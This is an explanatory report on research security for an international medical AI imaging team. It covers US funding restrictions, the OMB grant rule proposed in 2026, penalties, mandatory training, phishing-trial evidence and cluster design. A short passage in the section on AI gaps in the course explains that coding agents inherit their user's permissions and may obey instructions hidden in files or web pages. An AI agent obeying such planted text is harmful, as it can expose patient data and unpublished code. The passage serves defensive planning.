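According to Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance*, NSF has announced a policy that will prohibit certain collaborations between the senior researchers it funds and organisations on specified government lists. If the Section 1286 list is among them, NSF might have to forbid the Shanghai partnership instead of discussing it.

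### The application to the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses a decision matrix, a table that sets out how its funding offices should treat particular kinds of foreign ties. The department first issued it in June 2023 and published the current version on 9 March 2026.

Stony Brook University's *Department of Defense (DoD)* lists four factors that reviewers consider for each senior researcher: participation in foreign talent programmes; current or past funding from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; certain patent filings connected with those countries; and links to organisations on restricted-party lists. A grant from one of the four countries can prompt questions even if it ended years ago.

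The Department of Defense's risk matrix sorts reviewers' findings by severity. It identifies conduct for which the law rules out funding, and situations in which the department requires or suggests mitigation (Columbia University's *DOD Researcher Disclosure Requirements*). The 2026 version also covers certain co-authorships and the use of equipment from prohibited organisations (Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*). A memorandum from January 2026 added a central store of past reviews and annual spot checks on some existing awards, so screening no longer ends when an award is made (Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*).

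In June 2026 the X-ray team might have hoped for a mitigation plan, but in late July the Pentagon updated the Section 1286 list to name 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the earlier list had concentrated on institutions with links to military research, while the additions included broad civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. China Daily is a state newspaper and quoted only critical experts, but the change it describes is real. The Pentagon can no longer fund the team's fundamental research with its Shanghai partner, even if the X-ray model is harmless.

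The Americans might be able to take Pentagon money for their own part and pay for the Shanghai work from a private foundation, depending on how broadly officials read the ban. University of Kentucky's *DoD 2025 Decision Matrix Update* quotes the 2025 matrix as referring to collaborations "for the specific purpose of fundamental research" between American universities and listed ones. AAU summarises the underlying statute as a ban on funding universities that carry out such collaborations. On that reading, one professor's privately funded project could endanger a whole university's defence grants. Universities are also unsure whether a past job at a listed institution, or a single joint paper, counts as collaboration.

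### Thirty universities under review

The Pentagon soon gave universities a reason to choose the cautious reading. In August it began reviewing 30 American universities, which it did not publicly name, for suspected ties to the 130 institutions (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*). The universities had to examine their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to Peck's (2026) *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*.

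On 19 October the department announced that all 30 audited universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list. The department praised seven universities, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Southern California, for going beyond the minimum.

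The department's announcement is good evidence that the threat changed universities' behaviour but poor evidence about security, because the department was reporting on its own programme and did not show how many of the ties involved sensitive work or whether anybody had misused one. The 80 actions across 30 universities also average fewer than three each, which could mean that the universities had few such ties to begin with. The precautionary terminations are the most troubling, because officials rewarded universities for ending relationships that the list did not cover.

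China's Ministry of Commerce objected twice. In July it accused Washington of politicising and weaponising scientific cooperation. On 23 October the ministry called on the United States to stop its measures against Chinese research institutions at once, and accused it of coercing American institutions into "taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The ministry promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese institutions but did not name any.

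### How Britain, Canada and the Netherlands decide

Britain leaves more of these decisions to universities and offers them advice through the Research Collaboration Advice Team, a government service that began advising in March 2022. The team has 19 staff, 13 of whom are advisers based in five cities. The UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the team had dealt with more than 155 institutions in over 3,800 engagements and had managed over 500 cases, or about ten a month across the country. AI is one of the six topics on which the team gives the most advice.

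The figures show that universities use the service and that their staff raised most of the detailed cases themselves. The figures don't measure how good the advice was or how often anyone followed it. Two of the five most common issues in the team's list are "Specific Queries" and "Other". Institutions reported feeling more confident in a 2025 survey than in 2023, but the survey relied on their own ratings.

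British researchers still need government permission for some work. Many foreign students and researchers need a government certificate before working on certain sensitive subjects, and sending controlled technology abroad requires an export licence. The National Security and Investment Act also lets ministers review deals that give an outsider control of sensitive technology. A British version of the X-ray team could decide to continue despite the advisers' concerns about Shanghai, but it might need a certificate for the student and an export licence for some of the software.

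Since May 2024, Canada's federal research funders have used two published lists, one of sensitive technology areas, including AI, and one of about 100 research organisations, most of them in China, Russia and Iran. The funders will not support a project that aims to advance a sensitive technology if anyone working on the grant is currently affiliated with a listed organisation or receives money or in-kind support from one. Researchers must attest that they comply.

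Both conditions have to apply. The policy probably covers the X-ray team's Toronto group because they are writing code to train a new model, in which case they would have to make sure that nobody on their Canadian grant belonged to a listed organisation. If they were only using existing software to read scans, the policy would not cover them, because using a technology is different from advancing it.

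The Canadian approach is practical because researchers can read both lists before they spend three months on a proposal. But it rejects harmless projects that have a listed partner and can approve risky ones that don't. British advisers can weigh the details of a project, but two universities may hear similar advice and reach opposite decisions. Neither government has published evidence showing which approach prevents more harm.

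The Dutch government has so far relied mainly on advice, but wants to add checks on individuals. Since 2022, Dutch universities have been able to consult a national contact point, which draws on several ministries and the intelligence services, but the universities make the final decision. In April 2025, the government published a draft law under which a state body would screen researchers and master's students before they could work with the most sensitive knowledge. It expected about 8,000 screenings a year. The law would take part of the decision away from universities, which cannot search intelligence files and are badly placed to judge whether an applicant has hidden something.

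### The grant rule proposed in May 2026

American researchers may soon face a much broader restriction. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and 41 agencies and departments proposed to rewrite the general rules for federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the existing rules are presented as guidance, although many agencies have adopted them as regulations. The new rules would have regulatory force in their own right, and OMB's later amendments would automatically apply to all participating agencies.

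The text OMB (2026) published would bar anyone from using federal award money to support a collaboration with a "covered foreign country" or "covered foreign entity". The ban would cover travel, technical assistance and any indirect costs (the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration) related to the collaboration.

The definitions are very wide. A covered country is one that American law designates as a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern", or subjects to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence. "Country of particular concern" is best known as a term from religious freedom law, under which the State Department has applied it to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as well as China. OMB may not have meant to include every country with that label, but the wording would allow it. Covered entities include anything that a covered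 country owns or controls, which would include China's public universities whether or not they appear on a list.

OMB's proposed restrictions might apply even to some US allies. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at the campaign group Stand Up for Science, who pointed to chip export restrictions that the Biden administration placed on 17 EU countries, including Poland but not Germany. It would be strange for an agency to treat Poland as a security threat on this basis, and a final rule could easily prevent that by naming the countries it covers.

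OMB proposed two exceptions. An agency could allow a collaboration that a federal statute expressly authorises. The agency's head or a delegate could also allow one after deciding that it poses no risk to national security and is in the national interest. "No risk" is a demanding test, because almost any partnership carries some. OMB states in its explanation that the ban also does not apply to work that researchers pay for with non-federal money. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises universities to take stock of their foreign collaborations even where there is no direct federal funding, because of the indirect costs.

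The X-ray team would have to remove the Shanghai partner from everything that federal money supports. Paying that partner through the Toronto group would not help, since the ban also applies to organisations that receive part of another's grant. The German hospital and the Toronto group could still take part and receive a share of the grant, but only if the agency first decided that their involvement was justified and in the national interest. Officials would consider, among other things, whether the foreign partner offers expertise or data that the team could not reasonably find in the United States. The German hospital could cite its 400,000 scans, but the Toronto group might have a harder time because many Americans can write training code.

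The proposal would also give the final decision on discretionary awards to senior appointees in each agency, or people they designate. They would review every such award before the agency issued it, using their own judgement on whether it served the president's policy priorities. Scientific reviewers could only advise. A project might therefore satisfy both the scientists and the security staff but still be rejected because an appointee did not think a foreign partner was worthwhile.

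#### How it differs from the Wolf Amendment

OMB cites the Wolf Amendment as a precedent. Since 2011 Congress has used this clause in spending laws to stop NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific authorisation. Zhang points out that the similarity is limited, because the Wolf Amendment covers only one country and allows multinational projects. The OMB ban would apply to many countries and include multinational projects. A single Chinese laboratory in a consortium of 20 could prevent an American from using a federal grant to join.

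The Wolf Amendment is broader in one respect, because it applies to the agencies' spending generally, while OMB's rule would apply only to awards. In late 2023, NASA used the amendment's exception by giving Congress the certification that later versions require, so that NASA-funded researchers could apply to study Moon samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission. The researchers needed action by the agency's leadership just to apply, and few university projects would get that much attention.

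#### The fundamental research exemption

Stand Up for Science told OMB that the restrictions would "disqualify" grant-funded research from the fundamental research exemption. If this were right, export controls could apply to work that universities now share freely with their own foreign students, an effect well beyond stopping payments to certain partners.

The argument has some basis, because a ban on certain collaborators looks like the kind of security restriction that disqualifies research from the exemption. But the proposed ban limits how people spend federal money. It does not stop them from publishing or exclude individuals because of their citizenship. BIS's allowance for government-funded work may also help. Universities have accepted NASA grants with the Wolf restriction for years and have generally continued to treat the work as fundamental research. The exemption would probably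 survive in most cases, though OMB could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the rule.

If it did not survive, the X-ray team would not automatically need a licence for the visiting student, because many kinds of software need none, even for China. But someone would first have to classify the team's unpublished code and technology, and a university with thousands of projects would need a great many people to do this.

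#### Where the rule stands

Congress blocked the rule, but only for about three months. Section 157 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) forbids anyone to issue or finalise the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. AACOM's *President Trump Signs Continuing Resolution to Fund Government Through December 11* (2026) confirms that the delay was in the version that became law. The House passed that version, H.R. 6500, by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day. OMB had wanted the new rules in force by 1 October.

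On 7 December the rule was still a proposal. Congress was negotiating another short-term funding law, and Senator Collins and some House Democrats supported extending the block, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it has finished with the nearly 497,000 public comments it received. A final rule generally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication, so the earliest likely date is mid-January 2027. The X-ray team can still apply under the existing rules, but building a three-year plan around federal money for the Shanghai work would be unwise.

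### What happens to people who break the rules

Penalties for false disclosure depend on whether the researcher made a mistake or lied. An agency can reject an application, suspend or end an award, and temporarily bar a person or institution from federal funding. Someone who knowingly lies to a federal agency can also go to prison for up to five years. The government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim.

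Actual punishments are often much lighter. In 2023 Lieber was sentenced to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and restitution to the tax authorities. The same year, Stanford University paid $1.9 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for 12 academics in applications to several federal agencies. The payment was small for a university of its size, but losing eligibility for federal grants would have been disastrous, which helps explain why universities are so careful.

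Export control penalties are heavier on paper. A person who wilfully breaks the Commerce Department's rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The department can also impose a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can take away the right to export. A civil penalty does not require proof of intent, so an honest mistake about a student's citizenship could lead to one. Treasury enforces similar penalties under sanctions law, and the State Department does so under arms export law.

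The best-known university case concerns John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled technical data and took some of it on a trip to China. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and violations of the Arms Export Control Act. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011.

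Giving the two students the data without a licence was itself the offence, so prosecutors did not need to show that either was a spy. Roth argued that he had not known he was breaking the law, but the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled. Prosecutors did not charge the university.

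## What security training is required, and does it work?

The X-ray team's senior members have to take a course in research security before the team can apply for most American research funding. Section 10634 of the CHIPS and Science Act, now part of the U.S. Code, requires every covered individual listed on an application to certify that they completed training within the previous year. The university must certify the same for the covered individuals it employs.

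Congress also ordered online training modules on cybersecurity, foreign interference, and international collaboration and travel. The modules must also cover the rules on spending grant money, disclosing outside ties, and avoiding conflicts of interest and commitment. A researcher has a conflict of commitment when they owe two employers more time than they have, or when one employer forbids something they owe the other.

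Agencies had 12 months from 9 August 2022 to introduce the requirement, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The Department of Energy started first, almost 21 months late. NSF planned to start on 10 October 2025, but a government shutdown delayed the start, and NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) gives the new date as 2 December. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed in May 2026, according to *Applicant news* (2025) from the Fogarty International Center, NIH's global health arm. NASA's *Research Security Training Requirements* (2026) sets an August start.

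| Agency | Start | Who counts as a covered individual |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Applications due after 1 May 2025 | At least the principal investigators (the scientists who lead the project), co-principal investigators, project directors and project managers, and anyone doing those jobs under another title |
| NSF | 2 December 2025 | Everyone the applicant names as senior or key personnel |
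| NIH | 25 May 2026 | Senior or key personnel |
| NASA | 5 August 2026 | All principal and co-principal investigators, and other co-investigators who will spend at least 10% of their time on the project in any year |

The law requires the White House science office to keep the agencies' requirements consistent, but the agencies still define differently who must train. If a Toronto programmer joined the project as a co-investigator for 5% of their time, NASA would not require them to train, but NSF would if the application named them as senior personnel. *NASA Implements Research Security Training Requirement* (Krimmer, 2026) lists the Agriculture Department among the agencies that already had a training rule.

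Researchers must have completed the training within the year before they apply. A researcher who trains in March and applies the following February meets the rule, but one who waits until April to apply has to train again. Agencies have different rules for training after the award. Each NSF certification applies only to the proposed project, so someone with a five-year NSF grant and no new applications need not retrain, according to the questions and answers that accompany NSF's *Important Notice No. 149*. NASA also requires certifications from people on existing grants, with any annual progress report due from 5 August 2026, according to its *Research Security Training Requirement for Federal Financial Assistance Funding* (2026). A person who joins an Energy Department project late has 30 days to train, according to Utah State University, while NSF allows a year.

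Universities enforce the rule mostly through their own software. According to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*, the university's proposal system has, since 4 May 2026, blocked NIH applications from going to internal approval if a training record is missing or more than a year old. UT Austin tells researchers to finish the training at least 24 hours before the deadline so that staff can check that they have done so.

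Under a separate rule, institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a research security programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*, the programme must include cybersecurity, travel security, insider threats and, where appropriate, export control training. A checklist from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the minimum for travel training at once every six years. A researcher at a large university may therefore have to take more than one course.

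### Foreign partners, students and subcontractors

Foreign co-investigators have to complete the training if the agency counts them as covered individuals. The law has no exemption for people who live abroad or work for a foreign institution, and the agencies have not announced one.

The rules differ on who must certify that outside collaborators have trained. Under the statute, the German hospital's lead radiologist certifies their own training, and the American university certifies only that its own staff have trained. NSF requires the university to certify that all senior and key personnel have trained, so the university needs proof from the hospital. For NIH, Fogarty International Center states that all senior or key personnel on the application must certify, although it defines covered individuals as those "employed by the institution", which could exclude the radiologist. Utah State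 University asks outside personnel on its NIH proposals to certify, and a cautious team would have the radiologist take the course.

Because NSF lets the applicant identify the senior personnel, a team could leave a foreign partner with a small role off the list and describe the partner's contribution elsewhere in the proposal. Leaving off someone who leads part of the work would risk misleading the agency.

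When a partner institution receives part of the grant as a subcontractor, its senior people on the project must also complete security training. In *Research Security verifications needed for NSF, DOE, and USDA*, CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, lets them do so under their own institution's procedures. If an outside consultant counts as key personnel, CIRES will not submit the proposal until it has proof of training, so one person who forgets to train can delay everyone else.

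Some universities require training for more people than the agencies do. The University of Oregon's *Research Security Training* extends the requirement to any researcher on a subaward who contributes substantively to the science, whatever their rank, and to some contractors. NASA exempts civil servants and contractors who submit proposals to it or receive its funding. The Energy Department includes staff of its national laboratories, but employees of other federal agencies follow their own agency's rules.

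Students usually don't have to certify that they have taken security training. Congress asked for modules suited to undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but the training is mandatory only for those the funding agency designates as covered individuals. Columbia University warns that postdocs and graduate students may qualify, depending on their roles. NSF also requires universities to have a plan for training the students and postdocs it supports, and that training must cover research security threats and export controls.

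Applied to an NSF application from the X-ray team, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Person | Must they certify training? |
|---|---|
| American professor leading the project | Yes |
| German radiologist, named as senior | Yes, and the American university must vouch for it |
| Head of the Toronto group, paid through a subaward | Yes |
| Toronto programmer, not named as senior | No, although a university may ask for it |
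| Doctoral student visiting from Shanghai | Usually no |
| Administrator of the computing cluster | No |

If Shanghai pays the visiting student's costs, the student may not be covered by NSF's student training rule, which applies only to people NSF supports. Fogarty notes that international visiting scholars must still disclose foreign contracts and affiliations when they arrive, and that some need a management plan before they can take part.

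Agencies require training based on seniority, but much of the risk comes from access to the systems. The administrator can probably open every file on the cluster, and the student and the programmer may handle the code and weights every day. The professor, who has to train, may not have logged in for months. Agencies presumably chose senior people because they sign the forms and decide who joins a project, which makes sense for training on disclosure but much less for training on passwords.

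### The one-hour course

The government's original training consisted of four online modules of about an hour each. The SECURE Center, which NSF funds to help universities with research security, later condensed them into a single course. Columbia, one of the universities that use the course, says it takes one hour.

Universities may write their own courses instead, and federal agencies neither review nor approve them. The Energy Department treats the university's certification as confirmation that a course is adequate, though the university must keep records. The University of Oregon's course takes about 30 minutes. CITI Program's *Research Security Training (Combined) Refresher*, which the SECURE Center designed for people who have already taken its main course, takes 30 minutes or less. Training that lasts half an hour can therefore support the same certification as training that lasts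 four hours.

The SECURE Center's course follows Fatima Kiani, a fictional professor, through ordinary academic situations. The first part defines research security, introduces NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act, and describes the values of academic research, such as openness and competition on merit. It also includes a reminder that security policies must not discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin.

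In the second part, a research administrator explains to Kiani what belongs on the disclosure forms. The part's one real case is a professor at a Texas university who won nearly $750,000 from NASA while hiding a place in a foreign talent programme and the directorship of a foreign institute. The professor pleaded guilty to breaking NASA's rules and falsifying official documents, served time in jail, and paid a $20,000 fine and over $86,000 in restitution. As with Charles Lieber, the proven offence was concealment, and the course describes no theft of research.

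The third part contains most of the practical advice. In it, Kiani gives a talk abroad, shares data, plans a joint project, hosts a postdoc from a partner's laboratory and considers a job offer from a foreign university. For the trip, the course recommends a clean, encrypted laptop with only the necessary files on it. Before sharing data, Kiani should ask the university to check the recipient against restricted-party lists, arrange a written agreement and find out whether the transfer needs an export licence. The visiting postdoc should have access only to the information needed for the joint project.

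This is sensible advice, and much of it applies directly to the X-ray team, but some of the computing advice is dated. The course recommends changing passwords regularly. Under the federal government's own password guidelines, revised in 2025, system operators may not force routine changes without signs of a breach, because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. The course also warns that hackers can see anything sent over an unsecured network, which is usually untrue now that most websites encrypt their traffic.

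In the last part, participants judge whether five short cases are consistent with the values from the first part. In one, a researcher accepts money from a foreign organisation with unknown backers and agrees to keep it secret from the university. In another, a researcher turns down a respected Japanese expert to avoid the paperwork and the appearance of working with foreigners. The course presents excessive caution as a mistake too, which is unusual in security training.

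The training's tone and coverage have changed since an earlier version, the University of Michigan's *Research Security Training* (2024), which several universities developed from the same federal modules. That version warned that visiting students could be "bad actors". The SECURE Center's version instead advises hosts to check whether new collaborators are on restricted lists, and the visitor it describes is a postdoc. It also covers phishing, malware and incident reporting, whereas the 2024 version covered almost no cybersecurity beyond travel.

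### What the course omits about AI

The course's script does not mention AI, model weights, code repositories, shared computing clusters or chatbots. The closest example is a case of two laboratories in different countries sharing data on a secure platform, with the knowledge of both institutions. The case doesn't cover the questions that would matter most on a cluster, such as who else can log in and who closes a visitor's account after they leave.

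A university can use this course and comply fully, because the law's list of topics doesn't include any of these subjects. A general course also has to suit historians and marine biologists. But the X-ray team would need to add its own instructions, which could fit on a page:

- Nobody copies the new weights off the cluster before the planned release without asking a named person.
- Outside models must be in a file format that cannot run commands when someone loads it.
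- Each person uses a different login key for each computing centre.
- Patients' scans and unpublished code go only to AI services that the hospital and the universities have approved.
- Coding agents run in accounts that cannot open the patient data.

The last two matter more now than when the government designed its modules. An AI agent that writes and runs code usually has the permissions of the person who started it, so it can read, change or send whatever that person can. If somebody hides an instruction in a file or web page that the agent reads, the agent may follow it. A researcher could answer every question in the federal course correctly without having heard of this problem.

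The course's phishing advice also fits some attacks better than others. It tells learners to be wary when they are unsure of the sender, which would not have helped Song Wu's alleged victims, who thought they were writing to a colleague, or the people whose passwords UNC6508 recorded on a real login page.

### Training in other countries

Other governments mostly encourage training without requiring a certificate from each applicant. Britain has no equivalent of Section 10634, but its universities offer courses and draw on the Trusted Research guidance. CETaS has called for funders to make grants conditional on training, which would bring Britain closer to the American system.

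Canada's federal funders ask researchers to attest to their affiliations, but not to having taken a training course. The Canadian government publishes free training, and the University of Waterloo's *Research Security Training Modules* also offers staff the four American modules. The EU's non-binding 2024 recommendation encourages research organisations to train their people. Japan's 2021 policy on research integrity asks universities to train researchers and leaves the details to them.

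Australia's approach is better at reaching people below the top of a project. Its government and universities jointly wrote voluntary guidelines, revised in 2021, that recommend training for staff and research students who may face foreign interference.

In practice, the German radiologist and the head of the Toronto group would have to take a course written for Americans. Much of it concerns American disclosure forms, and it advises learners to consult export control staff, whom a hospital may not have. Agencies don't require a particular course, so the four partners could write their own, covering the American topics, German privacy law and Canadian funding rules. That would take someone a few weeks, so a small project is unlikely to do it.

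### Phishing training in field trials

Phishing training provides the best evidence on whether security courses change behaviour, because researchers can send fake attacks and count how many people fall for them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, reports the most informative recent trial, conducted at UC San Diego Health, a large American university hospital system.

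Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They had randomly divided the employees into a control group and several groups that saw training material whenever they failed a test. Some was a plain page of advice, and some was interactive.

On average, employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy.

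In about three quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

The researchers also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the hospital's compulsory annual cybersecurity course and how likely they were to fail a test. This part of the study wasn't randomised, and the course wasn't about research security. The result still counts against the legal requirement that researchers retrain within 12 months of each application, because it suggests that people who trained more recently aren't necessarily more careful.

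An older trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), had a more discouraging result. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who were sent to a voluntary training page after clicking became more likely to fall for later phishing emails, possibly because they took the page as a sign that the company was protecting them. Warnings attached to suspicious emails did help.

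In a 2024 follow-up, the ETH group found that the training's limited benefit came from the periodic reminder that phishing exists. The lesson made little difference because employees rarely read it. The researchers concluded that phishing is mainly a problem of attention. People who know what a suspicious email looks like still click when they are busy.

A 2009 trial at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 500 participants, had more favourable results. People who received training after clicking were less likely to be fooled again, and the effect lasted at least 28 days. The trial was much smaller and shorter than the later two, and attackers' emails were cruder then. All three trials tested brief lessons, so their results are weaker evidence about long workshops or conversations with a security officer. But the San Diego trial is strong evidence that the short online training most universities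 use has little benefit, if any.

### Forty people and one email

Training that helps each person only a little helps a large team even less. Suppose 40 people have accounts on the X-ray project and an attacker emails all of them. If each independently has a 10% chance of falling for the message, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^40, or about 98.5%.

If training cuts each person's chance of becoming a victim to 9%, the team's chance of having at least one victim falls only to 97.7%. With the 1.7-point improvement from San Diego instead, it falls to 96.9%. If only the six most senior members train, as federal rules might require, and each of their chances drops to 9%, the team's chance is 98.4%. To have even odds of no victims, the team would have to bring everyone's chance below 2%.

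The real chance of at least one victim would be lower than the calculation suggests for the same average click rate, because people in one laboratory share habits and warn each other, so failures cluster. A better email would raise that chance. At the 54% click rate that Heiding and colleagues measured for AI-written messages, an attacker who wrote to four people would get at least one click about 95% of the time, by the same calculation.

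Training still reduces the expected number of victims, from 4 to 3.6 in the example. This helps when each stolen password adds to the damage, but very little when one account is enough to reach the patients' scans. In that case, the team would do better to make sure that no single password gives access to the scans.

The same arithmetic helps the team with reporting. If each of the 40 people has a 5% chance of reporting the email promptly, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. Raising each person's chance to 10% increases the team's chance to 98.5%. One early report allows security staff to delete the message from other inboxes, block the attacker's website and reset the passwords of anyone who clicked.

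In a field trial, ETH researchers gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees kept using it throughout. Roughly a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes and about a third within half an hour. Reporting is much easier for a team than perfect caution, since a few alert people can protect the rest.

Each partner in an international team has its own security office, so if someone in Toronto reports an email to the Canadian university, the German hospital may not hear about it. The four partners need to agree in advance who passes warnings on, and training is a good time to give everyone that person's name and phone number. The partners should also promise not to punish people who admit to clicking a suspicious link, since someone who expects a reprimand may delay reporting it.

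### Evidence on the research security courses themselves

No published trial appears to have tested whether a research security course changes what researchers do. NSF says in its notice that its wider security efforts "are bearing fruit", with greater awareness and better understanding of what it expects, but it gives no figures.

Completion records don't show whether the training works. Where software blocks an application until everyone has trained, completion among applicants will be close to 100% whether the course is excellent or useless. Test scores are little better as evidence if a course lets learners keep guessing. In the University of Michigan's 2024 version, the narrator tells learners before the five closing cases that a wrong answer "won't impact you negatively". That is a reasonable way to teach, but it means that a certificate proves only that someone took the course.

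Confidence is also a weak measure, because researchers who feel better prepared may be more careful or may simply be less worried. The same problem affects the 2025 survey in which institutions rated their own confidence after using Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team. Focus groups don't show that training prevents security problems either. The SECURE Center used them to find out what researchers were asking and added material to its refresher course in response, which probably made the course more useful.

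Experience from university security offices is useful, but it is not a substitute for evidence that training changes behaviour. *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, includes panellists' advice to win support from university leaders and build relationships with agencies such as the FBI. That advice may well be right, but a programme can follow it and still fail to change how a postdoc stores login keys.

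A proper evaluation would be fairly easy because the agencies began requiring training at different times. Researchers could compare Energy Department applicants, who had to train from May 2025, with NIH applicants, who did not have to until a year later. They could check what share of each group declared on their forms the foreign posts listed on their published papers, and whether that share rose after training began. The comparison would be imperfect, because many scientists apply to several agencies and some agencies changed their forms at about the same time, but it would be much better than counting certificates.

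### Disclosure and asking for help

Training probably has a better chance of improving disclosure than of stopping phishing. A busy person has seconds to judge an email while an attacker tries to rush them, but someone filling out a disclosure form has time to read the instructions and can ask an office for help. If the American professor doesn't know that an unpaid visiting post in Shanghai must be disclosed, telling them should fix the problem.

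A one-hour course could also correct some of the honest mistakes that James and colleagues found, such as not realising that an email can count as an export, but it would not prevent deliberate concealment like Lieber's.

Certification also has a legal effect. NSF compares the training to a driving licence and warns that ignorance of the rules is no excuse for breaking them. A researcher who has certified that they took the course will find it harder to argue later that they had never heard of the disclosure rules. This helps the government prove that a false statement was deliberate, and it shifts some responsibility from the university to the individual. It may be one reason Congress wanted a certificate from every covered individual, even though accepting a university's word would have been simpler.

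Training can also tell people whom to approach when something feels wrong. The doctoral student from Shanghai might get a call from an official back home asking for the team's unpublished results, and might reasonably fear that reporting it would end the visit or endanger relatives. No federal training rule requires a short private conversation on arrival about who can help and what they will keep confidential, but it could matter more to that student than any module on federal policy.

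## How is trusted infrastructure designed?

Someone on the X-ray team will probably click on a malicious link eventually, however much training everyone takes, so the computing system has to limit what an attacker gains from one mistake. Designers layer defences because each one stops some attacks and misses others.

The main American guide for shared research clusters is NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223, 2024). Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 standard security controls to these clusters. AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July. A university building an AI cluster therefore has to start from the high-performance computing guidance.

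### Checking who logs in

Many research services use federated login for users from other institutions. A programmer at a university in Toronto who wants to use a cluster in the United States chooses the university from a list and signs in on its page. The university then sends the cluster a signed message confirming who the programmer is. The cluster never handles the password, and the programmer can no longer log in this way once the university closes the account. If the cluster's operators gave every outside user a local account instead, they would have no easy way to tell whether the programmer still worked at the university, and would have to rely on someone there to report when the programmer left.

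Federated login guards against impostors and forgotten accounts, but it makes the cluster depend on how carefully each university checks identities. A login key that a user saved on the cluster may also keep working after their university account is closed. Some data owners prefer to do part of the checking themselves. NIH, for instance, wants repositories of its restricted data to let it handle certain identity and access controls.

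To protect against stolen passwords, NIST recommends multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. A hardware security key is a much better second proof than a six-digit code. A victim can type the code into a fake page, and the attacker can use it within seconds, but the key is tied to the real site's address, so a fake page gets nothing useful from it. Either kind would have made the passwords that UNC6508 recorded less useful, although malware on a genuine server can still take over a session after login. Multi-factor login would not have stopped Linwei Ding, because he had a genuine account.

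### Dividing up the cluster

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access that a task requires. The Toronto programmer can edit the training code and start jobs, but cannot open the folder of patients' scans. A coding agent working for the programmer should have even less access. Guo and Tomlinson classify autonomous agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

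NIST applies the same idea to the machines by dividing a cluster into four zones.

| Zone | What happens there | A typical threat | A defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Users log in and move files in and out | Password guessing and hijacked sessions | Multi-factor login |
| Management | Administrators configure machines and schedule jobs | An intruder gains an administrator's powers | A separate network with its own login |
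| Computing | Jobs run | One user's data stays in a processor's memory for the next user to find | Resetting processors between jobs |
| Data storage | Users keep their files | Someone deletes or alters data | Strict permissions, and fingerprints that reveal changes |

Only the access zone connects directly to the outside world. Administrators enter through it like everyone else, then pass a further check to reach the management zone. The extra check is worthwhile because, on some clusters, someone who gains full control of one computing machine effectively controls all of them.

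Encryption can limit what administrators see. Encrypting a cluster's whole file system with one key stops a thief who steals the disks from reading them, but it doesn't protect users from each other or from the staff. If each user or group has a separate key, even an administrator can't read the stored files. While a job is running, however, its data sits unencrypted in the machine's memory, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read it.

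Researchers often resist these measures because they slow the work down. Machines that transfer large datasets often bypass the ordinary firewall, which would be a bottleneck. Scanning a petabyte of files for malware takes too long and slows other people's jobs. Restarting every machine after every job wastes computing time that researchers have waited weeks to get. Two cluster operators can both follow NIST's advice and still make quite different compromises between security and speed.

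### Rules for controlled data

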